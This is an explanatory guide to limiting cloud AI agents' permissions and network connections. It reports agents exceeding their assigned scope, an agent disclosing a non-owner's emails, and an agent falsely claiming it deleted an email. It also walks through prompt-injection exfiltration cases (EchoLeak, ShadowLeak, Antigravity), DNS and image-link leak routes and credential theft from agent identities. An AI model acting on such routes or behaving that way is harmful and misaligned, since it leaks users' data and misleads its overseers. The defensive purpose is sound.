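# Securing AI agents in cloud networks: excess permissions, unintended data flows and runtime network policy

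## How AI agents communicate in a cloud network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as calling a tool, then uses the result to choose the next one. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix software and process invoices. Many run in the cloud, on machines that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where they can reach databases, other programs and the internet.

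That reach causes two problems. An agent often holds more permissions than its task requires, which security engineers call over-privilege. It can also cause an unintended data flow, in which data moves to a recipient, or for a purpose, that the operator did not mean to allow. Operators respond by cutting permissions and imposing runtime network policy, a set of rules that a component outside the agent applies to each connection while the agent is running. Anyone who writes these rules has to know which connections an agent opens and what triggers them.

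### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model itself produces only text, so ordinary code around it, called the harness, opens connections and reads files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines the harness as the part that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and an execution environment.

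*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop through a single request: a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness first assembles a system prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory, the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools. It starts a message list with this prompt and the user's message, then sends the list to the model. The model replies with a call to the weather tool, with the user's location as an argument. The harness parses the reply, runs the tool, appends the forecast to the list and sends the list to the model again. The model then replies with a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps, and the harness then delivers an answer to the user.

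The input to each model request includes the system prompt and the preceding history as well as the user's words (*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, 2025). The message list only grows, so whatever an agent has read in one step is sent to the model again in every later step.

The model requests a tool, and the harness runs it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the point between these two steps the execution boundary, the only place where anyone can enforce a rule. An instruction in the system prompt can influence which action the model chooses, but the model may still choose a different one. A check at the execution boundary determines whether the harness carries out the chosen action.

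### One ticket through the support agent

In an invented example, a company's support agent answers 500 tickets a day and can read 200,000 customer records of about 1 KB each. The agent runs in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, assigns containers to machines, connects them to one another and restarts any that fail. It groups containers into pods, and each pod has its own network address. A workload is a container or any other running unit of software with its own identity and network access.

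The agent's operators have seen it open eight kinds of connection, and a single ticket can involve all of them. Suppose a customer submits a ticket saying the company charged her twice in September, with a bank statement attached.

The first connection happens before the harness reads any of this. The agent needs credentials to use the company's cloud resources, and it gets them from the metadata service, an address that software on the cloud machine can use to obtain temporary credentials. These credentials belong to a cloud role, a named set of permissions in the company's cloud account. Software that holds them can do whatever the role allows, whether or not the support task requires it.

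Next the harness fetches the ticket from the ticket service, which another company hosts. The harness has only the service's name, so it first sends the name to a DNS resolver, which translates names into IP addresses. An IP address identifies a machine or pod on a network, and a port number identifies the program there that receives the connection. Encrypted web traffic normally goes to port 443. The harness then connects to the ticket service. Traffic that leaves a workload is called egress, and this connection is external egress because it also leaves the company's own network.

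The harness sends the ticket, the system prompt and the tool descriptions to the model endpoint, the address where a model provider accepts requests. The model requests the customer's record, and the harness queries the customer database. Once the record is on the message list, the model requests the refund rules, and the harness calls the company's document search. Nothing in the container can open the bank statement's file format, so the model writes a short script to read it. The script first downloads a software library from a public package registry. The model then requests that the billing agent, which another team in the company runs, check the September charges and refund the duplicate. Finally, the model has the harness post a reply through the ticket service, and on its next turn it signals that it has finished.

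That makes six requests to the model. The harness read the customer's record once and sent it to the model provider five times.

### What the network reveals

Two of these connections use protocols designed for agents. The document search is a tool server, a service that offers actions or data to agents. The agent calls it over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model, not the programmer, picks the tool and its arguments. An MCP call over the network is a web request whose body contains the tool's name and arguments. According to Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), the current version of the standard also requires the request to carry the method and tool name in its headers, so that a component along the way can check them without parsing the body.

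The message to the billing agent goes over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains its four objects. An agent card is a file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is the unit of work, messages carry its text and data, and an artifact is what the task produces. The caller does not see the other agent's tools, memory or model. The support agent's operators can record that it asked for a refund and that the billing agent reported success, but they cannot see what the billing agent did in between.

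A rule based on addresses and ports cannot separate harmless MCP calls from harmful ones sent to the same server. To distinguish them, some component must read the application-level request, which contains the method, tool name and arguments. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, makes this request unreadable to anything between the two ends. An observer in the middle can still record the destination address and each packet's size, direction and timing.

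Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how much such an observer can infer. They captured 276,417 network flows from 3,114 agent runs, about 89 a run, across 20 kinds of task, and logged what the agent was doing at each moment. In one setup, which paired Anthropic's Claude Code harness with a DeepSeek model, the traffic from a web search looked quite different from that of a web page download. The harness delegates searches to the model's backend, so a search appeared as more traffic to the model endpoint, while a download brought DNS lookups and new connections to the site. A rule that blocks the open web would stop the download, but text from the web could still reach the agent through the model provider's search.

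The researchers then gave 13 existing traffic-analysis methods the packet sizes, directions and timing, with the addresses masked, and had them separate malicious runs from benign ones. All 13 were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but a program that labelled every run benign would have scored 90.4 per cent, because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better ones, caught 17 of 20. A defender inside the company also has the addresses and can do better, but the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets alone are poor evidence of what an agent is doing. However, *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found recognisable signatures in the volume and timing of agents' traffic, which an outsider on the network path could use to learn about the agents' users.

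### Why an agent's traffic depends on what it reads

A conventional service contacts the destinations that its programmers wrote into its code and configuration. A reviewer can list them by reading both, and if the service connects anywhere else, something has gone wrong. Heavier use increases the amount of traffic but doesn't change the destinations.

The support agent has no such list. Its developers wrote no code that names the package registry; the connection resulted from a bank statement in an awkward format. A question about opening hours would lead to a few requests to the model, one document search and a reply, with no call to the billing agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a function of the model, the prompt and all content that enters the context during a task. Code review does not cover the content that enters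 during a task.

Measurements are consistent with this, though they compare kinds of task rather than single documents. In Li and colleagues' data, runs that assessed scientific evidence averaged about 50 flows, while runs that operated interactive applications averaged about 219. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment with teams of two to five agents that all used the same small model, so differences between models could not explain the result. The kind of task still changed the number of rounds in which the agents coordinated, the size of their requests and the amount of tool use between them.

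*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that security architectures built on static permissions and predictable interactions do not suit agents. However, operators set the outer limit of what an agent can do through its tools, its credentials and the network routes open to its container. Only the agent's use of that access on a given day is unpredictable. A log of last month's connections shows a sample of that access, and a rare ticket can lead the agent to a destination that is not in the log.

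### Three causes of unintended data flows

An attacker can misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in what the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this works because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions inside a document. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its maker forbids. The victim of prompt injection is usually the user. In one case Willison reports, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in an online integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening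 a malicious site in a browser.

An agent in this position is a confused deputy, a trusted program induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes a low-privileged user who manipulates a high-privileged agent into doing what the user could not do directly. The customer who writes to the support agent cannot access the customer database, but the agent can, and it acts partly on what the customer writes.

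Vendors sell filters that look for injected instructions. Willison distrusts claims that such a filter stops 95 per cent of attacks. Even at that rate, someone who sent 20 tickets would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, and a real attacker would learn from the failures.

An agent may share too much even without an attacker. Tran and colleagues describe an agent that handles a scheduling request and passes calendar details to an outside booking service without human review. A rule that lists permitted destinations would let the message through, because the booking service is legitimate and the problem is the message's content. Podala Narasimha classes such events as "benign failure", a category that also includes invented facts and runaway loops.

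An agent may also exceed its scope because doing so serves its goal. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it because invoices need signatures. Even if the vendor is approved and the sum is within the limit, renewal means signing a contract, a task nobody gave the agent. An employee would have asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because the case fell outside its rules. *Subjects, Not Authors* discusses a real incident from an evaluation of agents. The report on that incident found that a production harness and system prompt can reduce agents' measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though not to zero. In the incident itself, the agents went beyond their assigned task, and only the boundary that the operators could enforce contained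 them.

These causes need different remedies. A filter for hostile text does not help with the booking service or the subscription, because neither involved hostile text. A limit on what an agent can reach or send works regardless of the cause.

### When injection does most harm

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct an agent to send out the private data. An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot complete the theft. External communication is the hardest to remove because almost anything can serve as a channel, including a request to another service, an image loaded from an address the attacker chose, or a link that the user clicks.

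Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session, that is, one run with a fresh message list:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

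If a task needs all three, the agent's actions should require human approval or another reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes of state. When the support agent orders a refund from the billing agent, no data leaves the company, so the action falls outside the trifecta but counts under the Rule of Two.

The support agent has all three properties on every ticket. Strangers write the tickets, the agent can read 200,000 customer records, and it posts replies to an outside service, orders refunds and can download from a public registry. Meta discusses possible fixes for a hypothetical email assistant, and the same fixes would have mixed success here. The company could accept input only from trusted senders, but that would defeat the purpose of a support desk. It could withhold the customer records, but the agent could then answer only general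 questions, not questions about a particular account. It could also have a person approve every reply. At one minute each, approving 500 replies a day would take more than eight hours, and Meta warns that users may confirm without reading.

A better compromise is to give each ticket its own session, which can read only the record of the customer who wrote in. An injected ticket could then extract about 1 KB, the attacker's own record, instead of the some 200 MB exposed now. Restricting replies to the person who opened the ticket does not help by itself, since that person may be the attacker. Even with separate sessions, a tampered page in the document search could still cause the agent to send an honest customer's record to an outside address, and only a limit on the agent's connections would stop it. Separate sessions also depend on the ticket service having verified who the writer is. If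 a stranger can open a ticket under a customer's email address, the agent will fetch that customer's record and send it to the stranger.

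## Map the agent's connections and the ways data could leave

To limit an agent's connections, its operators first need a list of them. A useful list gives each connection's purpose, its accountable owner, the kind of data it carries and the direction in which the data moves. Tran and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A list of addresses would cover only the sender and the recipient.

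### Finding the agents

A company may run agents that its security staff don't know about. *Agentic security*, a post by AWS about guidance it wrote with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, attributes this to the growing number of developers, including people who use low-code tools. It reports that 80 per cent of organisations have adopted AI but only 10 per cent govern it. *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, a Help Net Security article on the same guidance, cites a 2025 IBM finding that organisations with a high level of ungoverned "shadow AI" paid on average $670,000 more per breach. These figures cover AI in general, not only agents. IBM's comparison also does not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost, since companies that lose track of their AI tools may be careless in other ways.

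Every agent needs a model, which makes unregistered agents easier to find. Security staff can search DNS logs for machines that looked up model providers' domain names. Cloud audit logs can record calls to models sold by the cloud provider. Invoices and stored API keys point to other models in use. A match doesn't prove that a program is an agent, because a program that sends text out for translation also calls a model. The reviewer still has to check whether the program runs tools based on the model's replies.

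Stored credentials are also worth searching for, because each key could let the agent make a connection that no log shows yet. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), the builders' own account of nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, describes an audit that found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub key and credentials for Amazon's model service. On another machine, any program could read the file that held all of an agent's credentials.

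Some agents run entirely outside the company's network. For example, an employee may connect a work mailbox to an assistant hosted on a software vendor's servers. The company's only record of this may be its list of outside applications to which employees have granted access, so the search for agents has to include that list.

### What each log records and leaves out

A cloud provider's flow log records the addresses and ports at both ends of each connection and the amount of data, but not the content. On AWS, it also omits two of the support agent's eight connections, those to Amazon's DNS server and the metadata service, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*. AWS may skip other records when it runs short of internal capacity.

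According to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, the service samples packets at a rate that customers cannot adjust, and connections with more packets are more likely to appear in the logs. Some configurations then keep only half of the resulting entries by default. A library download of several megabytes will probably be logged, but a single request containing one customer's 1 KB record may not be. Google also samples outgoing packets before the firewall acts on them, so an entry may describe a packet that the firewall blocked.

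Kubernetes creates further gaps in the log. Google Cloud's *About traffic flows* explains that traffic between two pods on the same machine never leaves it, so it does not appear in the log unless the operators turn on a separate setting. If Kubernetes places the support agent and the billing agent on one machine, their connection is missing from the log until a restart moves one of them to another machine. Traffic from a pod to the internet normally carries the machine's address instead of the pod's, so the log shows which machine contacted the package registry but not which pod.

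Matching flows to workloads has become easier on AWS. Since June 2026, a flow record can include the tags that customers attach to machines and network interfaces, which they previously had to look up separately (AWS, *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata*, 2026). Pods on the same machine usually share its tags, so a tag may identify the machine but not the container that made the connection.

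**DNS logs** record the names that software looks up, which helps when an address in a flow log belongs to a hosting company that serves thousands of sites. According to AWS, an entry also identifies the machine that sent the query. Kubernetes clusters usually run their own DNS service, which forwards outside lookups, so that machine may be the one running the DNS service rather than the agent's.

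DNS logs are a poor measure of how often an agent uses a destination. AWS's *Resolver query logging* explains that the resolver logs only the queries it cannot answer from its cache, so an agent that handles 500 tickets a day may leave far fewer than 500 entries for the ticket service. Queries to an outside resolver appear in the flow log but not in the DNS log, so the newsletter Last Week in AWS advises blocking outbound traffic on port 53, the standard DNS port. Software that sends its lookups inside encrypted web traffic avoids both the DNS log and the port block.

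A service mesh is a layer of proxies, usually one beside each workload, that carries traffic between workloads inside the company. The proxies can log which workload called which service, when, and with what result, so the logs can distinguish the document search from the billing agent even after Kubernetes reassigns their addresses. If a tool server uses the current version of MCP, a proxy can also log the tool's name from the request headers, but not its arguments. The logs don't include traffic that bypasses the proxies. When the agent itself encrypts a connection to an outside service, a proxy can record little more than the destination and the volume of data.

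**Cloud audit logs** record which role called the cloud provider's own services, what it did and to which resource. By default, AWS does not record operations on stored data, such as reading a file, unless the customer turns this on and pays for it (*Logging data events*). Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar default, with an exception for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. With these defaults, a company can see who created a storage folder but not that an agent has read every file in it. To see queries to the customer database, the company needs that database's own query log.

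These logs don't record why a connection was made, so operators also need the harness's log of the tools it ran, with times and arguments. Suppose the harness ran a script for a ticket at 14:02, the DNS log shows a lookup of the package registry four seconds later, and the flow log shows several megabytes arriving on the same machine. Together the three entries explain the download. The harness log alone would not be enough, because it records that the script ran but not which connections it opened.

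### The support agent's inventory

The operators can now fill in a row for each of the eight connections. They mark a connection as needed if the task fails without it, replaceable if the agent could get the same thing more safely, and unexplained if nobody can account for it.

| Connection | Purpose | Owner | Data sent | Data received | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | Turn names into addresses | Platform team | Names of destinations | IP addresses | Needed |
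| Model endpoint | Choose actions, write replies | AI team | Tickets, customer records, earlier tool results | Text and tool requests | Needed |
| Hosted ticket service | Fetch tickets, post replies | Support team | Replies | Tickets and attachments from strangers | Needed |
| Customer database | Look up the customer's account | Customer data team | Customer's identifier | Records of about 1 KB | Needed |
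| Document search | Find the rules that apply | Support team | Search terms | Internal pages | Needed |
| Billing agent | Check charges, make refunds | Finance team | Customer and disputed charges | Reported result | Needed |
| Cloud metadata service | Obtain cloud credentials | Platform team | Request for credentials | Temporary credentials | Replaceable |
| Public package registry | Fetch libraries for scripts | None | Names of packages | Code written by strangers | Unexplained |

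The metadata service can be replaced because Kubernetes can issue the agent a workload identity, a verifiable identity of its own that the cloud provider exchanges for credentials. The agent then doesn't need the whole machine's credentials.

The registry takes more work to assess. Suppose 60 runs contacted it in a month, and the harness log links 52 of them to tickets with bank statements attached. The company can avoid those downloads by installing the library in the container beforehand. The tickets don't explain the other eight runs. Until somebody can explain them, the registry stays off the allowlist, the list of destinations the policy permits.

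The table's column for data received matters as much as the one for data sent, because received data can carry injected instructions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating web pages, uploads and emails as hostile once they enter the model's context, and handling tool outputs defensively. The tickets in the table should be treated as hostile too. The risk from the internal pages depends on who can edit them, and the risk from the billing agent's answers depends on what that agent has read.

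Marking a connection as "needed" approves the connection, but not everything the agent could do with it. Comparing the permissions the agent holds with those it uses is a separate task.

### How long to watch

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. At 500 tickets a day, the support agent would complete 15,000 runs in that time.

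Suppose the agent needs a connection in only one run in 10,000, perhaps to a currency service for refunds to a few foreign customers. If runs are independent, the chance that none of the 15,000 runs uses it is 0.9999 to the power 15,000, or about 22 per cent. In that case, an allowlist built from the logs would omit the connection. The policy would then block it about 1.5 times a month, and each time a legitimate ticket would fail.

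If a connection occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is about *e* to the power −*np*. The operators would need about 30,000 runs, or 60 days, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the connection to the currency service, and about 92 days for a 99 per cent chance. An agent may also have several rare connections. If it had ten, each occurring once in 10,000 runs, the chance of missing at least one in 30 days would be about 92 per cent.

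The real chance of missing a connection is usually higher. If the logs capture only half of the connections because of sampling, the chance of never seeing the currency service rises from 22 to 47 per cent. Ticket topics also change over the year, so a month of logs from October will miss connections the agent makes only for tax questions in January. Logs can also expire before the team analyses them. Google Cloud keeps flow logs for 30 days by default, so a team that watches for 30 days and starts its analysis a week later has lost the first week.

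The agent may change during the month. AWS warns that model updates, revised prompts and new tools alter an agent's behaviour, and advises operators to re-evaluate it after such changes. If the support team revised the prompt every two weeks, each version would complete only 7,000 runs, and the chance of missing the currency service in those runs would be about 50 per cent.

Watching for longer also leaves the agent running longer without the new policy. Help Net Security points out that under the guidance the highest-risk agents are the ones running while the data is being collected. If the support agent's currency lookup were blocked, a colleague would have to handle one or two tickets a month, while an unneeded open connection could expose customer records every day. It makes more sense to stop watching after 30 days and look for rare needs in other ways, such as reading the tool definitions,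 asking the owners in the table and replaying unusual old tickets in a test environment.

### When the baseline contains the problem

A baseline records what an agent did, including anything it should not have done. Suppose the support agent has always put the customer's whole record into its search terms. A month of logs would contain thousands of examples, and a program that learns normal behaviour from those logs would treat this as normal. If someone had planted an instruction in an internal page before the month began, the connection it caused would also be in the logs, and software that turns observed traffic into an allowlist would permit it.

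How often an agent uses a connection is a bad test of whether the connection is legitimate. A fault in the agent's design can show up in nearly every run, while a legitimate need may come up once in 10,000 runs. The reviewer should ask the owner what each connection is for, however common it is, and read a sample of what the agent sends over it. For example, if an agent were including customer records in its search requests, the owner would notice after reading ten of them.

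Maiti's team divided its agents into types and listed the destinations each type needed for its work, instead of deriving the lists from traffic. Research and development agents could reach Anthropic's model service, GitHub and the project-tracking service Linear. Operations agents could reach the model service and two messaging services, Slack and Telegram. Lists made this way don't carry over improper connections from past traffic, but they can omit a destination that nobody remembered the agents needed, so it is best to compare them with the logs.

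However, every destination on those short lists accepts free text. An agent that can post a message to Slack or open an issue on GitHub can include a patient's details in the text, and the network rule will still allow the connection.

### Seven ways data could leave

The inventory lists the agent's connections in ordinary use. To judge the risk, operators also need to ask how data could reach the wrong recipient, either through one of those connections or by some other route.

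| Route | Example in the support agent | Log that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved host | A script sends a customer record to an outside site | Flow log for the address, DNS log for the name |
| Approved host that accepts free text | A reply on the ticket service contains another customer's record | Harness log or the ticket service's history |
| DNS | A script places data inside a name that it looks up | DNS query log |
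| Tool server | Search terms contain account details | Harness log or the tool server's request log |
| Another agent | A refund request includes the customer's whole record | Harness log; the service mesh shows only that a call took place |
| Logs | The harness copies full prompts to a store that many employees can read | Audit log of reads from the store, if the company has enabled it |
| Links in the agent's output | A reply contains an image whose address includes customer data | Web proxy log for the reader's browser; the harness log has the reply's text |

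Only the first row involves a forbidden destination, and a default-deny policy, which blocks every connection not expressly allowed, handles it well. Data can still leave through DNS under that policy if the resolver looks up any name. The resolver passes an unfamiliar name to the server responsible for that domain, whose operator can read any data in the name even if the agent never connects to the returned address. A domain name holds at most 253 characters, so sending one 1 KB record would take at least four lookups, and sending the whole customer database would take at least 800,000. Caching makes DNS logs unreliable for counting, but it doesn't prevent this leak, because the resolver has no cached answer for a name that carries new data.

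A tool server or another agent may pass on the data it receives. Tran and colleagues observe that defences inside an agent cannot track data after the agent sends it. The support team can see what its agent sent to the billing agent, but the finance team has to say where the billing agent sends it next. The owner of each of these two connections should record in the inventory where the data goes next.

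Logs belong on the list because recording an agent's activity to make it visible also copies the data it handles. The SANS and AWS guidance tells companies to keep every prompt, tool call and response so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. If every ticket resembled the one about the double charge, in which the harness sent the customer's record to the model five times, a month of full prompts would hold five copies of up to 15,000 customer records, or about 75 MB. Some people who can read the logs may not have permission to read the customer database.

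### A leak through a permitted channel

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what strangers could get out of working agents. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, each on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent storage and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers then used and attacked them for two weeks. The paper presents eleven case studies of agent failures and also describes attacks that did not work.

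In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, each with a sender, message number and subject line, and most were unrelated to the researcher. When asked, it also supplied the text of nine unrelated emails. In another case, an agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when a researcher asked for the entire email, the agent provided it without removing the number or bank details.

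In such a leak, the data leaves through a channel the owner opened for conversation. A flow log would show only the agent's usual connection to its messaging service, so finding the disclosure would require a record of the messages. The study does not show how often such leaks happen, because the researchers set out to show that the weaknesses exist and gave the agents far more freedom than a careful company would. Still, like the agents in the study, the support agent takes requests from strangers and replies to them.

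The study gives another reason to build the inventory from logs. One agent reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had actually erased its own local mail setup, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. An operator who asks an agent which services it uses may also get a confident but wrong answer.

### A leak through the agent's output

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from the published findings of the security company Aim Security. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and place internal data in the address of an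 image in its answer. The employee's application would then fetch the image automatically, sending the data out without a click.

To keep data from leaving, Microsoft let the application load images only from approved domains. But one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data could still leave through a permitted host. An allowlist can therefore fail if a service on it forwards requests elsewhere, and the inventory should record which approved hosts do this.

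Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw was publicly disclosed in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral also mention changes that strip certain links and images from incoming external content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

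Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection turned into actual data theft in a production AI system. An earlier flaw in the same product, Microsoft's Copilot, weakens the claim. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect sensitive data from a mailbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

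In a leak of this kind, the request comes from the reader's application or a service acting for it, so the agent's own flow log would not record it. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, was even harder for a company to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how hidden text in an email could lead the research agent to search a connected Gmail inbox and visit a URL that contained the results. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request could be missing from every log the customer kept. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a public campaign against users.

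Employees often read the support agent's replies by opening the ticket in a browser. The inventory therefore needs a ninth row for the program that displays the replies, noting whether it loads images or shows links. Amazon closed a similar route in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links, and the support team could have the ticket page show the agent's replies as plain text.

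## Find and remove permissions the agent does not need

An inventory shows where an agent connects, but what it can do there depends on its permissions. These come from several places, which different teams usually manage. The agent's effective permissions are everything it can do with all these permissions combined, including actions that other programs carry out at its request.

### Where an agent's permissions come from

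The support agent has no cloud role of its own, so the metadata service gives it the role of the machine it runs on. That role has to include every permission that any pod on the machine needs, and each pod can use all of them.

The agent also has a Kubernetes service account, an identity that every pod receives inside the cluster. Pods that do not specify an account share the default account of their namespace, a named division of the cluster. The default account has very few permissions at first, but if a team adds one for a single pod, every pod that shares the account gains it.

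The agent also gets permissions from access tokens for outside services, such as the hosted ticket service. Many services issue these tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give a program access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth token has scopes, which limit the kinds of request the program can make with it.

Some agents work under a person's login, as coding assistants often do, and can reach whatever that person can. Another problem arises when an agent has broader access than the people it serves. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company-wide assistant that lets employees read source code their own accounts can't open.

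An agent can also use its tools to do things it has no permission to do itself. The support agent cannot access the payment system, but the billing agent will refund a charge at its request. Goel calls this privilege amplification and gives the example of a sandboxed agent that can start a company's deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so the agent can change production systems despite the sandbox.

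A credential permits an action only if every limit on that credential allows it. For example, an OAuth token can read a mailbox only if its scopes cover mail and the account behind it has access to that mailbox. If *R* is the set of actions a credential's role allows and *S* is the set its scopes cover, the agent can perform the actions in *R* ∩ *S* with that credential. Permissions from separate credentials add up, so an agent with several can perform the actions in (*R*₁ ∩ *S*₁) ∪ (*R*₂ ∩ *S*₂) ∪ …, plus whatever its tools do on request.

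Tightening one credential can therefore achieve nothing if another gives access to the same data. Suppose the support agent's database login could open only one customer record at a time. The agent could still reach all 200,000 records if the machine's role could read the storage folder that holds the database's nightly backups.

An agent may use surplus permissions even when nobody is attacking it. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including one that ran shell commands, and tested it on work that needed only reading and writing files. The agent used the shell in 4 of 10 runs. In another test, it accessed secrets stored in its environment variables in all 10 runs. These rates are rough, since 4 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 17 and 69 per cent, and Goel chose the scenarios to illustrate the risks. Still, the results suggest that telling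 an agent to stay within its task is a weak substitute for removing the permission.

### The default identity on Google's Vertex AI

Agents often have too many permissions because their operators accepted a platform's defaults. Agent Engine, part of Google's Vertex AI cloud service for building AI applications, runs agents that customers write. *Double Agents*, a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, examines the identity an agent received when its developer didn't choose one (covered in The Hacker News, March 2026).

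The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them. The credentials belonged to a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work in a customer's project. The researchers could use them to read every file in the project's storage buckets, and an agent that only converted currencies would have had the same access.

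The credentials also worked outside the customer's project, letting the researchers download container images that Google keeps private and read deployment files in a project that Google manages. The researchers could not access one restricted bucket, and Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering Google's production images.

The credentials' scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. The service agent had no permissions in those services by default, so the scopes alone gave it no access. However, if an administrator had later given the account access to a Drive folder, the scopes would not have blocked that access. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports the reverse in another Vertex AI feature, Ray on Vertex AI, where the account's role allowed it to obtain credentials for other accounts but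 the token's narrower scopes blocked the attempt.

Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so its study shows what a hijacked agent could reach, not how easily someone could hijack one. In practice, a developer might deploy a ready-made agent that someone has tampered with. Two months before Unit 42's study, Shparaga and Hasson published a different route to the same service agent. A user with permission to update an agent could add a tool and obtain the service agent's credentials, which also gave access to other people's chat sessions. Anyone who can change an agent effectively holds all of its permissions, so a review has to cover those people too.

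Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed their report to the product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with an account they create and restrict.

Google has since added a safer option, a separate identity for each agent. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended this only for test environments. In 2026, Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* announced its general availability on Agent Runtime, the new name for Agent Engine. An agent with its own identity starts with access to a model and to its own logs, metrics, sessions and memories.

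The developer still has to request this identity with a setting at deployment. Otherwise, the agent runs under a service agent or a service account, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. That documentation doesn't state whether Google has reduced the old service agent's access to storage. Customers with older agents should check which identity each one uses and what that identity can read.

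### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an intruder took data from many companies by using the permissions of Drift, an AI chat agent for websites from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other systems, notably Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift stored OAuth tokens for these connections.

The security company Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens (Salesloft, *Trust Center*). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. Drift's email tokens also gave the intruder access to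 a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, described its own loss. The stolen credential let the attacker list the types of data in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, count its accounts, contacts and users, and export the text of its support cases. The export took just over three minutes. Cloudflare then searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. A website chat tool may need to open a support case, but it probably does not need to export the text of all of them.

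The security company Sophos also used Drift, from the same compromised vendor, but had not connected it directly to Salesforce. Sophos (2025) reported that this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

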